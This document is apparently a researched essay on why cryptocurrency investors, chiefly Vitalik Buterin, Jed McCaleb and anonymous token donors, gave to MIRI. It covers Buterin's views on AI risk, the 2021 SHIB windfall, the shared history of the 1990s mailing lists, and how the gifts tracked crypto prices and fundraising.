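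One reason is that he expects defences to improve too. In July 2025 he responded to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems rapidly become superintelligent and may wipe out humanity. The section headings of his response, as *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* (2025) lists them for a narrated version, call doom from engineered diseases, hacking and superhuman persuasion each "far from a slam-dunk". He included a graph of the falling number of bugs per thousand lines of software. If defenders can use AI to make vaccines and secure their computers, an attacker will face stronger defences than today's. MIRI would naturally answer that a superintelligence could find an attack no defender had thought of. Neither side can settle this from past experience, because no one has ever had to defend against anything much smarter than people.

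Buterin also admires Yudkowsky's ideas outside AI. In June 2022 he tweeted that he wanted the world to be more like dath ilan, a fictional parallel Earth that Yudkowsky invented (Locke, 2022, *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin bashes ultrawealthy for buying 'wasteful zero sum crap'*).

Buterin probably recommended MIRI's book as well. Blockchain.News' *Vitalik Buterin Highlights Superintelligent AI Risk* (2025), a note for traders, reports that on 12 August 2025 he shared a link to a book that sets out the basic case for seeing superintelligent AI as uniquely risky. The note doesn't name the book, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, fits the description and came out the following month. However, he was not among the roughly two dozen endorsers on the book's praise page as of December 2025. Even if he did recommend the book, he may have thought it stated the case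 well without accepting its conclusion.

Buterin's gifts to MIRI make sense even if he was less pessimistic than MIRI and thought humanity would probably be fine. A one in ten chance of catastrophe is still far higher than most people would accept for anything else, and very few organisations were working on AI risk in 2017.

### Different remedies

The larger disagreement between MIRI and Buterin is over what to do. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that protect them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, and to be more careful with those that make attacks easier. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on the first year of this programme, he explains that the name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He would also like AI to develop as a tool that extends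 human thinking, eventually through direct connections to the brain, so that people keep some control over a world with superintelligence.

In 2023 he complained that the AI safety movement's main message to developers seemed to be "you should just stop". He thought more developers would listen if the movement also gave them something worthwhile to build.

Buterin is also more afraid than MIRI of what governments might do with AI. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and AI could replace them. If surveillance were automated too, a small group might hold on to power forever. He therefore distrusts plans to prevent a disaster by giving a few people great power and hoping they use it well. He asked his followers on social media whether they would rather see a single organisation get a ten-year lead in advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years. He ran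 nine versions of the poll, and a majority chose to wait each time. The samples were small and his followers are not typical, but the result made him wonder whether an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing a few companies.

He doesn't think spreading AI widely would solve the problem either. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI system improves at the same steady percentage rate, the leader's proportional advantage stays the same. But if that rate rises as systems become more capable, a small lead keeps growing, and one sudden discovery could let whoever owns it take over everything.

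By January 2025 Buterin's proposals had moved closer to MIRI's. He suggested making people legally liable for harm that AI causes and, if this wasn't enough, creating a worldwide "soft pause" button on AI hardware that would sharply cut the available computing power for a year or two at a critical moment. MIRI's policy team works on similar controls over chips. But he saw the pause as a backup that would buy time for defences, while MIRI wants a halt to come first and last as long as necessary.

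Buterin returned to the subject in late 2026, in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander about "Plan C", in which laboratories that care about safety try to get ahead of less trustworthy ones and then push for a worldwide halt. He objected that even the careful laboratories would come to distrust each other, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He preferred wider access to open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* adds international oversight and cryptographic checks to his proposals.

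MIRI also has reason to reject Plan C, since it doesn't believe any laboratory could control a superintelligence, however careful its staff. But the same belief gives it little reason to support Buterin's alternative, because if the technology kills everyone no matter who builds it, giving more people access makes things worse.

### Where else Buterin's money went

Buterin's gift to MIRI in May 2021 was a small part of what he gave away that month. The creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke currency or "meme coin" with a dog as its mascot, had sent him about half of all its tokens without asking, because they wanted to use his name in their marketing. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper, and Buterin wanted to get rid of them before the bubble burst.

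He described what happened next in a March 2026 post, which CoinDesk covered (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy...*). He phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet. He needed to add it to another from a paper in his backpack, presumably to recover the secret key. He then sold what SHIB he could for ether, gave $50 million to GiveWell, and divided the remaining SHIB between an Indian Covid fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

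The table lists his main gifts that month. Ether is valued at about $4,170, the price MIRI used for the gift it received, and SHIB at what the recipients got for it.

| Recipient | Purpose | Gift | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoRelief | Covid relief in India | SHIB and 500 ether | $500 million |
| Future of Life Institute | risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons | SHIB | $500 million |
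| GiveWell | cost-effective charities, mostly in global health | 13,292 ether | $55 million |
| MIRI | AI risk | 1,050 ether | $4.4 million |
| Charter Cities Institute | new cities with their own rules | 500 ether, reportedly | $2 million |
| Methuselah Foundation | research on ageing | meme coins | unclear |

By these figures, MIRI received less than half a percent of the total. That share understates how important MIRI was to Buterin, because he expected the SHIB to raise far less. Few people were buying it in large amounts. When he sent the Indian fund its share, a tenth of all SHIB available, the price fell by a third, according to Fortune (2021). He expected FLI to get $10–25 million for its half, but it got about $500 million.

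If he expected the same from CryptoRelief's half, he thought he was giving away roughly $85 million to $115 million, excluding the Methuselah Foundation. About 4 or 5 percent of that was for MIRI, and about half or more was for GiveWell. MIRI and FLI together would have received between a sixth and a quarter, though FLI had also promised to work on dangers other than AI.

Buterin seems to see AI as one of several serious problems, alongside disease, poverty and ageing. He gave GiveWell twelve times as much as he gave MIRI, which would be unlikely if he cared only about AI risk. Part of CryptoRelief's money later went to Balvi, his own research initiative, which funds vaccines, cheap tests, masks and other protection against airborne disease. This work fits his preference for defensive technology, and he has been more personally involved in it than in any other cause on the list.

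However, the size of each gift is only a rough guide to Buterin's priorities. GiveWell directs money to charities that can use tens of millions of dollars for work such as malaria prevention. The ether Buterin gave MIRI was worth almost two thirds of what MIRI spent that year, and a much larger gift might have done little more good. India was also in the middle of a terrible wave of Covid, and there was no comparable emergency in AI.

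Some of the ether he gave MIRI may also have come from his sales of meme coins. If so, he gave it partly because he suddenly had a fortune he didn't want to keep. That would explain why he gave that week, but not why he chose MIRI over other charities.

### His quarrel with the Future of Life Institute

FLI received more than eight times as much from the SHIB as MIRI received from all its donors from 2013 to 2024. Buterin wrote his March 2026 post because he had come to dislike how FLI was using the money. When he made the gift, FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major existential risks, along with work to promote peace and better public reasoning. It later made cultural and political campaigning its main method. According to Buterin, FLI justified this on the grounds that AI was advancing quickly and somebody had to counter the big AI companies' lobbying.

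He called FLI's approach to biological weapons "very fragile". FLI wanted AI models and DNA-making machines to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often trick a model or retrain it. He feared that people who relied on such refusals would next want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy" company dominate the world. He also pointed out that governments tend to exempt their own security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often part of the danger. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public. But he praised some of its recent work, including a declaration on AI that had support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians. FLI did not immediately respond to CoinDesk.

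Parts of this criticism would apply to MIRI, which has also moved from research to public campaigning and policy. A halt that exempted armies and intelligence services would fail by MIRI's standards as well as Buterin's. His fear of a single dominant company applies much less, since MIRI doesn't want any company to build superintelligence. He has made no publicly known large gift to MIRI since it changed its strategy, though his two known gifts leave a small part of his total unaccounted for, which he could have given at any time. He gave to MIRI only occasionally before the change too, so the lack of a large recent gift may not mean he disapproves.

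### The other named donors

Jed McCaleb's reasons are much less clear. He had been thinking of a gift before MIRI contacted him in 2013, but what drew him to MIRI is not on record. He may have liked seeing a charity use the currency he had helped to create. He gave again later, so his support wasn't a single impulse. But he has also founded the Astera Institute, a nonprofit whose projects include research on building general AI by imitating the brain. Someone who fully accepted MIRI's present position would be unlikely to fund that research.

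Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden both gave bitcoin in December 2017. Neither seems to have explained the gift in public, and their other donations are not on record. They gave during a fundraiser, which suggests that they were following MIRI's appeals but does not show whether they agreed with MIRI's arguments, liked its staff or wanted their gifts matched.

The three poker players included MIRI among the ten charities whose donations they matched that month, and their campaign matched donations to MIRI again in 2018. They must have thought well of MIRI to choose it, but they were backing a whole list of charities, so their support is weak evidence that they were especially worried about AI. The amount MIRI received is even weaker evidence, because the sponsors of a matching campaign set the limits, while other people's donations determine how much each charity gets. MIRI's own supporters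 had given enough to reach its limit.

### The donors who said nothing

The anonymous donors of 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2026 gave about $20.5 million of the roughly $27 million that MIRI has received from crypto-linked donors. Any general claim about why crypto investors support MIRI therefore has to rest mostly on the writing of Buterin, who gave about a fifth of the total.

His views are also a poor guide to those of the other donors. He writes long essays on almost everything he cares about, while they gave anonymously. They could be more frightened of AI than he is, or much less. Their anonymity isn't evidence either way, because anyone who owns millions of dollars in tokens has good reason to hide that from thieves.

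The MKR donor gave twice, at least two and a half years apart, and spread the larger gift over five years, which suggests a lasting commitment to keeping MIRI going. The early 2026 donor offered enough money to bring a fundraiser up to its goal, and so had presumably read what MIRI planned to do with it. Both donors acted as if they took MIRI's work seriously, but someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Soares and had no firm view about extinction could have acted the same way.

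## How close were the donors to MIRI's community?

Before they first gave, MIRI's named crypto donors seem to have been more familiar with its ideas than with its people. Vitalik Buterin had picked up much of his thinking by reading LessWrong and related sites, and in 2019, after his first gift, he still called himself "more of an outsider". Jed McCaleb became an adviser to MIRI, but the earliest known mention of that role dates from about two years after he donated his XRP. Cryptocurrency and MIRI both have roots in a few 1990s mailing lists, which helps explain why people around MIRI heard about bitcoin so early but explains very little about the largest gifts.

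### The mailing lists of the 1990s

The Extropians were technology enthusiasts, mostly libertarians, who hoped that science would let people live far longer and settle space. They talked mainly on an email list. A LessWrong post, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists among the prominent members Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and three people who worked on early forms of digital money: Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo. Its writer went through the archive and was surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk the members had already covered in 1996.

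The Extropians came to see digital cash as key to bringing about the future they imagined, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *how extropian quest for digital cash secured our trips to the stars*. Finney, who received the first bitcoin transaction, shared their other interests. When he died in 2014, a cryonics organisation froze his body in the hope that doctors might one day revive him. Members of the Extropians' list had often discussed cryonics, according to Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*.

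Some of the same people wrote to the cypherpunk list, which began in 1992. Cypherpunks wanted to protect privacy with strong cryptography rather than rely on governments. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts by Dai to the Cypherpunks list from 1994, the Extropians list from 1997, SL4 (a list where Yudkowsky was also active) from 2002, and LessWrong from 2009. In November 1998 Dai proposed b-money, a design for anonymous electronic cash. In October 2004 he started a thread on SL4 called "SIAI's direction" (SIAI was MIRI's abbreviation at the time).

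Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of bitcoin, wrote to Dai before publishing the design. In the email, which Dai later quoted in the LessWrong discussion *bitcoins are not digital greenbacks*, Nakamoto said a paper was about to be released that "expands on your ideas into a complete working system". But the cryptographer Adam Back had noticed the design's resemblance to Dai's ideas and sent Nakamoto to Dai's page, so Nakamoto must have had much of the design already.

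Dai is the best-documented link between cryptocurrency and MIRI's community, but MIRI's public list of larger donors doesn't include him, Finney or Szabo. The mailing lists brought together people who liked the same strange ideas, some of whom later built LessWrong while others helped prepare the way for bitcoin. Buterin was about four years old when Dai proposed b-money, and this shared history is only distantly connected to a gift of ether in 2017.

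### Bitcoin on LessWrong

LessWrong's first post about bitcoin, "Making Money With Bitcoin", appeared in early 2011, when one bitcoin cost 91 cents, according to Alexander's *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018). Gwern, a prolific writer on the site, thought the price might someday pass $10,000. He also quoted a political blogger who argued that even a one in a million chance of success would justify buying a few bitcoins, but recommended no more than ten. The thread drew about a hundred comments before dying down.

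Dai joined it on 25 February 2011. A user posing as an AI devoted to making paperclips had asked him about bitcoin, and he explained that he hadn't created it. According to Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011), he also began mining, which means running software that earns new bitcoins.

MIRI had an early connection to bitcoin. A later LessWrong post, *Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool*, mentioned that Thomas McCabe, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's old name), was running GetBitcoin, a service that handled money for bitcoin users. The post also suggested that readers who had lost interest in bitcoin might send what they had left to the institute. A former MIRI intern recalled writing software to handle McCaleb's XRP, and said the job led them to buy more bitcoin and look into Stellar.

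In January 2015 another post urged readers with a high tolerance for risk to buy bitcoin, and again drew about a hundred comments. LessWrong's activity that year was a fraction of what it had been, and the site recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017, according to the EA Forum. LessWrong was therefore at its quietest in the years when ether was cheapest. MIRI's largest token gifts were not in bitcoin, so advice to buy bitcoin in 2011 can explain few of the fortunes behind them, unless early bitcoin buyers later moved into ether.

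### How many readers got rich?

Scott Alexander's post reviewed how well the community had used this early advice. He used a survey of readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, which shared many readers with LessWrong. By December 2017, 9 percent of respondents had made at least $1,000 from crypto. Among those who had found the blog through LessWrong, 15 percent had made more than $1,000, and 3 percent more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. In 2011 he had agreed with the posts and looked up how to buy bitcoin, but stopped because it seemed like a lot of work. In 2016 he told his father to buy ether, and his father made a hundred times his money, but Alexander never bought any.

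These percentages are a loose guide to the people who were on LessWrong in 2011. Alexander used all the readers who came to his blog from LessWrong as a stand-in for its long-time regulars, but some of these readers must have discovered LessWrong after bitcoin became expensive. The survey also missed regulars who didn't read his blog or didn't respond. The post doesn't give the number of respondents in either group. It reports profits at the market's peak, and anyone who kept their bitcoin lost more than four fifths of its value over the next year.

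The survey also lacks a good comparison group, such as programmers of the same age who had never read LessWrong. Without one, we can't tell whether fifteen percent is high or ordinary for that group, or whether LessWrong made people more likely to buy bitcoin. A reader who analysed the survey data found a correlation of 0.07 between how favourably people rated the rationalist community and how much they had made from crypto, so the ratings account for about half a percent of the variation in profits.

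The survey is most useful for explaining the smaller gifts to MIRI. If a few percent of LessWrong's readers had made $100,000 or more, it's no surprise that people outside the handful of named donors gave MIRI about $165,000 in crypto in December 2017. But a $100,000 profit isn't enough to fund a $1 million gift, and the results Alexander published cover profits, not gifts to MIRI.

Alexei Andreev is one documented case of the overlap. He has given MIRI $71,763, including any matching money, though it is unclear whether any of this came from crypto. In a reply to Alexander, he wrote that LessWrong was a hub for clever contrarians when bitcoin appeared, a social factor he thought others had missed. He also said he had trusted a newer token without feeling he had to understand its technology in detail, because its team seemed credible and he saw nobody dispute the technology.

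Alexander suggested another possible connection, which is that people in this community are unusually willing to act on a small chance of an enormous payoff. He gave cryonics and bitcoin as examples, and noted that many people justify working on superintelligent AI by the vast scale of the future, even though any one person's efforts will probably make little difference. Someone with that temperament might buy ether in 2014 and give to MIRI in 2017, so crypto wealth and MIRI's donors could overlap even without personal ties.

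Yudkowsky was wary of the lesson because he saw no general rule that would have led him to buy and hold bitcoin without also wasting money on many schemes that promised similar returns. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, so its case for action doesn't depend on a tiny probability. The long odds could still have attracted a donor.

### Thiel, McCaleb and Buterin

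Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, indirectly connects MIRI to Buterin. His foundation has given MIRI $1,627,000 by MIRI's count, almost exactly as much as Jaan Tallinn has given in his own name. MIRI classes it as a past donor, so it has given almost nothing since 2021. In 2014 the foundation awarded Buterin a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to work on their own projects instead of attending university. There is no evidence that Thiel introduced Buterin to MIRI, and his involvement isn't needed to explain how Buterin, by his own account, found these ideas.

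McCaleb's link to MIRI was more direct. Some time after his XRP gift, he wrote a guest post, *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, for one of its winter fundraisers, probably in 2015. The biography at the end calls him an adviser to MIRI, but what he did in that role is not public. He wrote that he donated because he expected human-level AI much sooner than most people did and thought it could be very good or very bad for humanity. He also liked that MIRI was working on AI systems that could reliably learn human values, and that as a nonprofit it didn't need to make money from its research.

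These are milder versions of MIRI's arguments. McCaleb never mentioned extinction, and he worried about people using AI incorrectly, whereas MIRI worries mainly about systems that nobody can control. He was writing to persuade other donors, some time after his first gift, so the post isn't conclusive evidence of what first drew him to MIRI. But it makes it unlikely that he was only promoting XRP.

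Both men have also supported LessWrong, which publishes a ranking of donors to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that maintains the site. McCaleb is first with $1 million and Buterin is second with $993,000, together about 45 percent of all the amounts shown. The next donor has given $308,000. McCaleb has given more to Lightcone than to MIRI, while Buterin has given MIRI more than five times as much as Lightcone.

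These gifts almost certainly came after each man's first gift to MIRI, because LessWrong had no full-time team until late 2017 and that team took the name Lightcone in 2021. The ranking is therefore good evidence that both donors value the community now, but it does little to show that loyalty to the community caused their earlier gifts. Community members think of them as benefactors. In *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, Alexander thanked Buterin, Tallinn and McCaleb for supporting MIRI and Lightcone.

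Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he had absorbed effective altruism by reading LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and GiveWell, and he remembered the movement's attitudes from about ten years earlier. He distinguished this online version from the one people meet in person, especially in Berkeley, where MIRI is based and where he thought the focus on AI was much stronger. He "fully identified as EA" when he received the dog-themed tokens in 2021, but he considered his gifts that year typical of the online version because the largest share went to public health.

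He had sounded more distant in *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an earlier interview for the same podcast. MIRI was still the only group working on AI risk that he remembered funding, but he found it hard to tell from outside which charities were doing serious work, and said that even MIRI had its fair share of critics. He also said he didn't know Paul Christiano, then one of the best-known AI alignment researchers. Somebody who had spent much time with MIRI's staff would very probably have heard of Christiano.

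Buterin did have one friend who shared these interests, Jeff Coleman, who came from Toronto and worked on Ethereum. Coleman was a great fan of the unusual decision theories that MIRI and LessWrong discussed, and he promoted concern for the long-term future among Ethereum developers. Buterin understood the theories well enough to write about how they might apply to programs on a blockchain, but he thought some enthusiasts credited them with almost magical powers. Ethereum conferences had also hosted workshops with people from AI safety. Still, Buterin described the people in Ethereum who cared about these ideas as a small pocket.

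### The attempts to reach Buterin in May 2021

Members of the effective altruism movement tried to influence Buterin just before his largest gifts. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* reconstructs the events from Facebook discussions. Between 7 and 10 May, Greg Colbourn noticed Buterin's large holdings of meme coins and suggested that someone ask him to cash out about $1 billion for the movement's causes. Another member warned against asking on Twitter, because traders would realise a huge sale might be coming and the price would fall. People looked for Buterin's email address, and one wrote to his father on Facebook. The father's answer was non-committal, but the sender thought the message would get through. Buterin began giving the money away on 12 May.

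Despite the confident title, the people involved doubted that they had caused the gifts. Colbourn wasn't sure they could claim credit but thought they "might well have had some influence". Another person who had tried to contact Buterin was equally unsure. Buterin already had his own reasons to hurry, since he thought the coins could lose 90 percent of their value by the next day.

His earlier giving is stronger evidence against the idea that they led him to MIRI. In 2019 he named his four main charities as the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor people), SENS (which funds research on ageing) and MIRI. Apart from the Indian Covid fund, much of his giving in May 2021 looks like larger donations to the same causes, with GiveWell for global poverty and health, the Methuselah Foundation for ageing, and MIRI again. A message from a stranger might have made him act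 a few days sooner, but he already knew about MIRI.

After this gift, charities in the movement set up Ethereum wallets that require several people to approve each payment, so that they could accept large gifts safely. That would make similar gifts easier in the future.

### Channels for other people's money

The community also built organisations that brought MIRI money from people with no known personal connection to it. Raising for Effective Giving, which encourages poker players to donate to charities that effective altruists favour, was the partner in the December 2017 matching campaign. According to MIRI, the campaign raised $4.5 million for ten organisations in less than three weeks, including the players' match. MIRI also lists $204,167 from Raising for Effective Giving itself. Here the network probably helped decide where the money went, because the players chose the charities with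 a partner that already thought well of MIRI.

Rethink Charity Forward's fund probably had less influence on the Canadian ether investor's choice of MIRI in 2018. The fund existed to give MIRI's Canadian supporters tax relief, so its users had presumably chosen MIRI already. It may have made the gift larger. Using the fund doesn't show that the donor knew anyone in the community, since MIRI could have pointed any Canadian supporter to it.

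### Did ties replace the argument?

A donor might come to MIRI's argument through friends or favourite writers and then judge it independently. A donor could also give because the people seem clever and likeable, rather than because of the argument. Or a donor might accept the argument first and make friends in the community afterwards. The donor would have ties to MIRI in all three cases, so we can't tell from the ties alone which happened.

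The order of events, and whether a donor has ever disagreed with MIRI, help in judging whether the donor gave out of loyalty. Buterin read LessWrong, published his own essay on AI risk in July 2016, and gave to MIRI in December 2017. He has since disputed both the size of the danger and the remedy, and publicly criticised the Future of Life Institute after giving it a very large sum. This is consistent with his having met the argument through the community and then thought about it for himself. If he had given mainly out of loyalty, he would probably have kept quieter about his disagreements.

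McCaleb's closeness to the community is harder to judge. According to Astera Institute's *Jed McCaleb*, he is the institute's chief executive for "Neuro & AGI", so he leads work towards the kind of technology MIRI wants to stop. Yet he has given $1 million to the organisation behind LessWrong. He may like the people and ignore their conclusions, or he may accept that AI is dangerous and believe his own approach is safer. The dates of his later gifts to MIRI would help show which is true. If he kept giving large sums after MIRI began calling for a halt, he was presumably supporting the people more than the policy.

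The most useful evidence would be about people who didn't give, but nobody seems to have collected it. Many investors became rich from ether, and in 2019 Buterin complained that most of them were not excited enough about philanthropy. If LessWrong readers gave to MIRI far more often than equally rich investors who had heard the same arguments elsewhere, that would suggest they gave because of the community rather than the arguments. It would also help to know whether LessWrong readers with large profits gave even when they doubted the danger from AI.

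Even a donor who fully accepted the argument about superintelligence needed some trust that MIRI's people would do good work on the problem. Open Philanthropy had been unsure how good MIRI's research was, even with expert reviewers. Buterin admitted that he found such judgments hard to make from outside. But he had been reading the community's writers for years, and that may have been enough to make MIRI seem a sensible place to send $764,000.

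## Did the gifts follow crypto prices, fundraising or MIRI's pessimism?

Crypto prices explain the timing of MIRI's large crypto gifts better than fundraising or pessimism does. About 95 percent of the known crypto money up to the end of 2025 arrived in the boom years of 2013, 2017 and 2021. Even counting gifts from early 2026, nearly nine tenths of the money came before MIRI's leaders began telling the public that humanity was probably doomed. Ordinary donations depended much more on whether MIRI was asking for money.

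### How MIRI's public statements darkened

MIRI has warned of disaster since the early 2000s, but for years it expected to have time and a fair chance of preventing it. A participant in one of its public question sessions recalled that, two years earlier, MIRI had thought it had a "medium" probability of success. In its 2016 case for donations, MIRI wrote that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 or 150 years away.

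MIRI's tone became more urgent in 2017. Its April strategy update gave several reasons to expect artificial general intelligence sooner, including the success of AlphaGo, a program that had beaten top human players at Go. MIRI still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would build artificial general intelligence by 2035. Its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted a new essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which warned that people who hold back will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case". But MIRI's December appeal still described a route to a good outcome, in which a careful project would build a deliberately limited AI system and use it to end the immediate danger. MIRI thought no existing project was good enough to do this, though one might become good enough.

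The much bleaker statements began after the 2017 research had failed. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim", according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity", an April Fools' joke that expressed real pessimism. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarises the post as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plan for alignment that could plausibly work, and that people should improve the odds as much as they can anyway. The reply describes the framing as depressing and demotivating for its writer, but accepts that others might react differently. Later that year Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".

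In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. MIRI made a halt its main policy goal the same year. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among its researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence. The 2025 book was titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky's private pessimism predated his public statements. In *Full Transcript*, a record of his February 2023 interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, he dates his despair to 2015. Elon Musk had attended a conference on the danger from AI, and the result was OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considered close to the worst possible response. He kept working through his remaining ideas for years, and by 2023 he felt he could say what he thought without people dismissing him. A donor who knew him well might therefore have heard about his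 pessimism long before the public did.

### Fourteen years in one table

The labels in the outlook column are judgements based on these documents, and several years could reasonably be labelled slightly differently. Contributions for 2026 include only the two large gifts that MIRI has announced.

| Year | Crypto market | Fundraisers | MIRI's public outlook | Known crypto gifts | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
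| 2013 | boom | two | worried but hopeful | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
| 2014 | falling | two | worried but hopeful | not published | $1.2 million |
| 2015 | low | two | worried but hopeful | not published | $1.6 million |
| 2016 | recovering | one | worried but hopeful | not published | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | boom | one | more urgent | $2.7 million | $5.8 million |
| 2018 | slump | one | more urgent | $1.1 million | $5.5 million |
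| 2019 | low | one | more urgent | not published | $4.5 million |
| 2020 | rising | none | main research has failed | not published | $7.6 million |
| 2021 | boom | none | grim by late in the year | $20.0 million | $25.8 million |
| 2022 | slump | none | humanity very likely doomed | not published | $1.6 million |
| 2023 | recovering | none | doomed without a halt | $9,582 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | rising | none | doomed without a halt | $9,998 | $0.6 million |
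| 2025 | record, then falling | one | doomed without a halt | $118,510 | $2.3 million |
| 2026 | falling | none known | doomed without a halt | $2.9 million (probably) | at least $12.9 million |

### Prices fit most of the large gifts

If prices drive crypto gifts, the large ones should cluster in booms, whether or not MIRI is fundraising. Seven of the nine known gifts above $250,000 came in the boom years of 2013, 2017 and 2021. Even without the MKR donor's gift, those three years account for 86 percent of the known crypto money up to 2025.

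The two exceptions are the $1.02 million from Canada in 2018, when ether had lost much of its value, and the $2.9 million from early 2026, when ether was about 40 percent below its latest peak. If the 2026 donor was indeed an ether investor, both donors could still have been very rich, because early buyers had made large gains even at those prices.

The boom of 2024 and 2025 is a bigger problem for this explanation. Bitcoin rose to nearly double its 2021 peak, yet MIRI received only $128,508 in tokens over the two years. A prediction of another windfall, based on 2017 and 2021, would have been badly wrong. This may well be because MIRI's largest crypto donors were mostly ether investors and ether barely beat its old record, but it is easy to find such a reason afterwards.

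### Fundraising fits the small ones

Only about 7 percent of the known crypto money up to 2025 arrived during a fundraiser, nearly all of it in December 2017. The share rises to 17 percent if it includes the $2.9 million from early 2026, which the donor offered because a fundraiser had fallen short. MIRI was not running a fundraiser in May 2021. It called Vitalik Buterin's gift that month a surprise, but did not say how the MKR gift came about. Its staff may have discussed the MKR gift with the donor for months, or even asked for it.

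The December 2017 gifts can't be used to separate the three explanations, because a boom in crypto prices, a fundraiser and a more urgent message from MIRI coincided. But MIRI put little pressure on its supporters to give. Before raising twice its highest target, it told them that its reserves were unusually strong, so this might be a better year than usual for long-time donors to consider other projects.

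Ordinary donors seem to give much more when MIRI asks. Contributions fell every year from 2022 to 2024, when MIRI ran no campaigns, and nearly quadrupled in 2025, when it ran one. About 350 people gave to that fundraiser, almost the same as the 358 in December 2017. Between the two, MIRI had gone from hiring engineers to predicting human extinction, and crypto prices had gone from a peak to a slump. Neither change made much difference to the number of donors, although more than half of those in 2025 were new.

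### The bleakest statements came too late

Crypto gifts almost stopped after 2021, but they should have grown if pessimism attracted crypto donors. The Bankless interview is probably the best test, because Yudkowsky told an audience of crypto investors that he saw no likely way for humanity to survive. MIRI received $9,582 in tokens in the year of the interview, even though the hosts sent listeners to its website and mentioned that Buterin had donated.

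However, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure what he would do with another $50 million. MIRI was keeping "the last giant crypto donation" in reserve until it found a good use for it, and he gave this restraint as the main reason to trust MIRI with more. Listeners who believed him could reasonably have kept their money or given it to a group that had a plan for it.

His TIME article a month later was the magazine's most visited page for a week. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and the public was paying far more attention to AI than before. Yet MIRI's total contributions fell by a quarter in 2023. In 2024 prices rose and the alarm was as strong as ever, so contributions should have been high if they followed either prices or pessimism. MIRI took in $595,907, less than in any other year since 2013. The lack of a fundraiser explains this much better, although MIRI also held none in 2021 and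 received a record sum.

MIRI's pessimism explains its non-crypto gifts better than its crypto gifts. In December 2025, when its message was the bleakest it had ever been, MIRI raised about twice as much in non-crypto donations as in December 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. But the book had also made MIRI much better known, and some of the new donors may have been responding to that.

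### Why the pattern is hard to read

The totals depend heavily on a few donors. Without the MKR donor, contributions in 2021 would have been about $10 million, and without Buterin too, less than $6 million, about the same as in 2017. Four booms are also too few to establish a regular pattern, especially when one of them brought almost nothing.

The three influences also affect one another. The 2021 boom filled MIRI's reserves, so MIRI stopped holding fundraisers and fewer people gave. Some of the drop that seems to come from the lack of fundraisers is therefore a delayed effect of the boom. Large reserves also weaken a donor's reason to give, even if MIRI's pessimism puts nobody off. In December 2024 MIRI told supporters that it did not urgently need more money. And because the bleakest posts appeared in 2022, just as crypto crashed, it is hard to judge how donors felt about the posts from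 a lack of large gifts that year.

Donors can also be persuaded years before they give. Buterin published his essay on AI risk 17 months before his first known gift. Someone whom "AGI Ruin" persuaded in 2022 might have owned ether that had just lost most of its value, and might have waited for a better price, as some donors told MIRI they were doing in 2019. Rising prices could then explain the timing of their gift even if MIRI's warnings were the reason for it.

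### The charge that rich donors pay for alarm

Some critics think the funding explains the alarm about AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that use similar language, and says they are not a grassroots movement but "a top down one."

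This argument can hold even if everyone is honest. A few rich people can fund groups they already agree with, those groups can then hire staff and buy publicity, and the public may hear far more alarm than if donors had backed a wider range of views. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) supports part of this, reporting that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to make elite institutions take the danger seriously, and that campaigners have recently turned to social media. Money can evidently buy an audience there, since all the videos on one group's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

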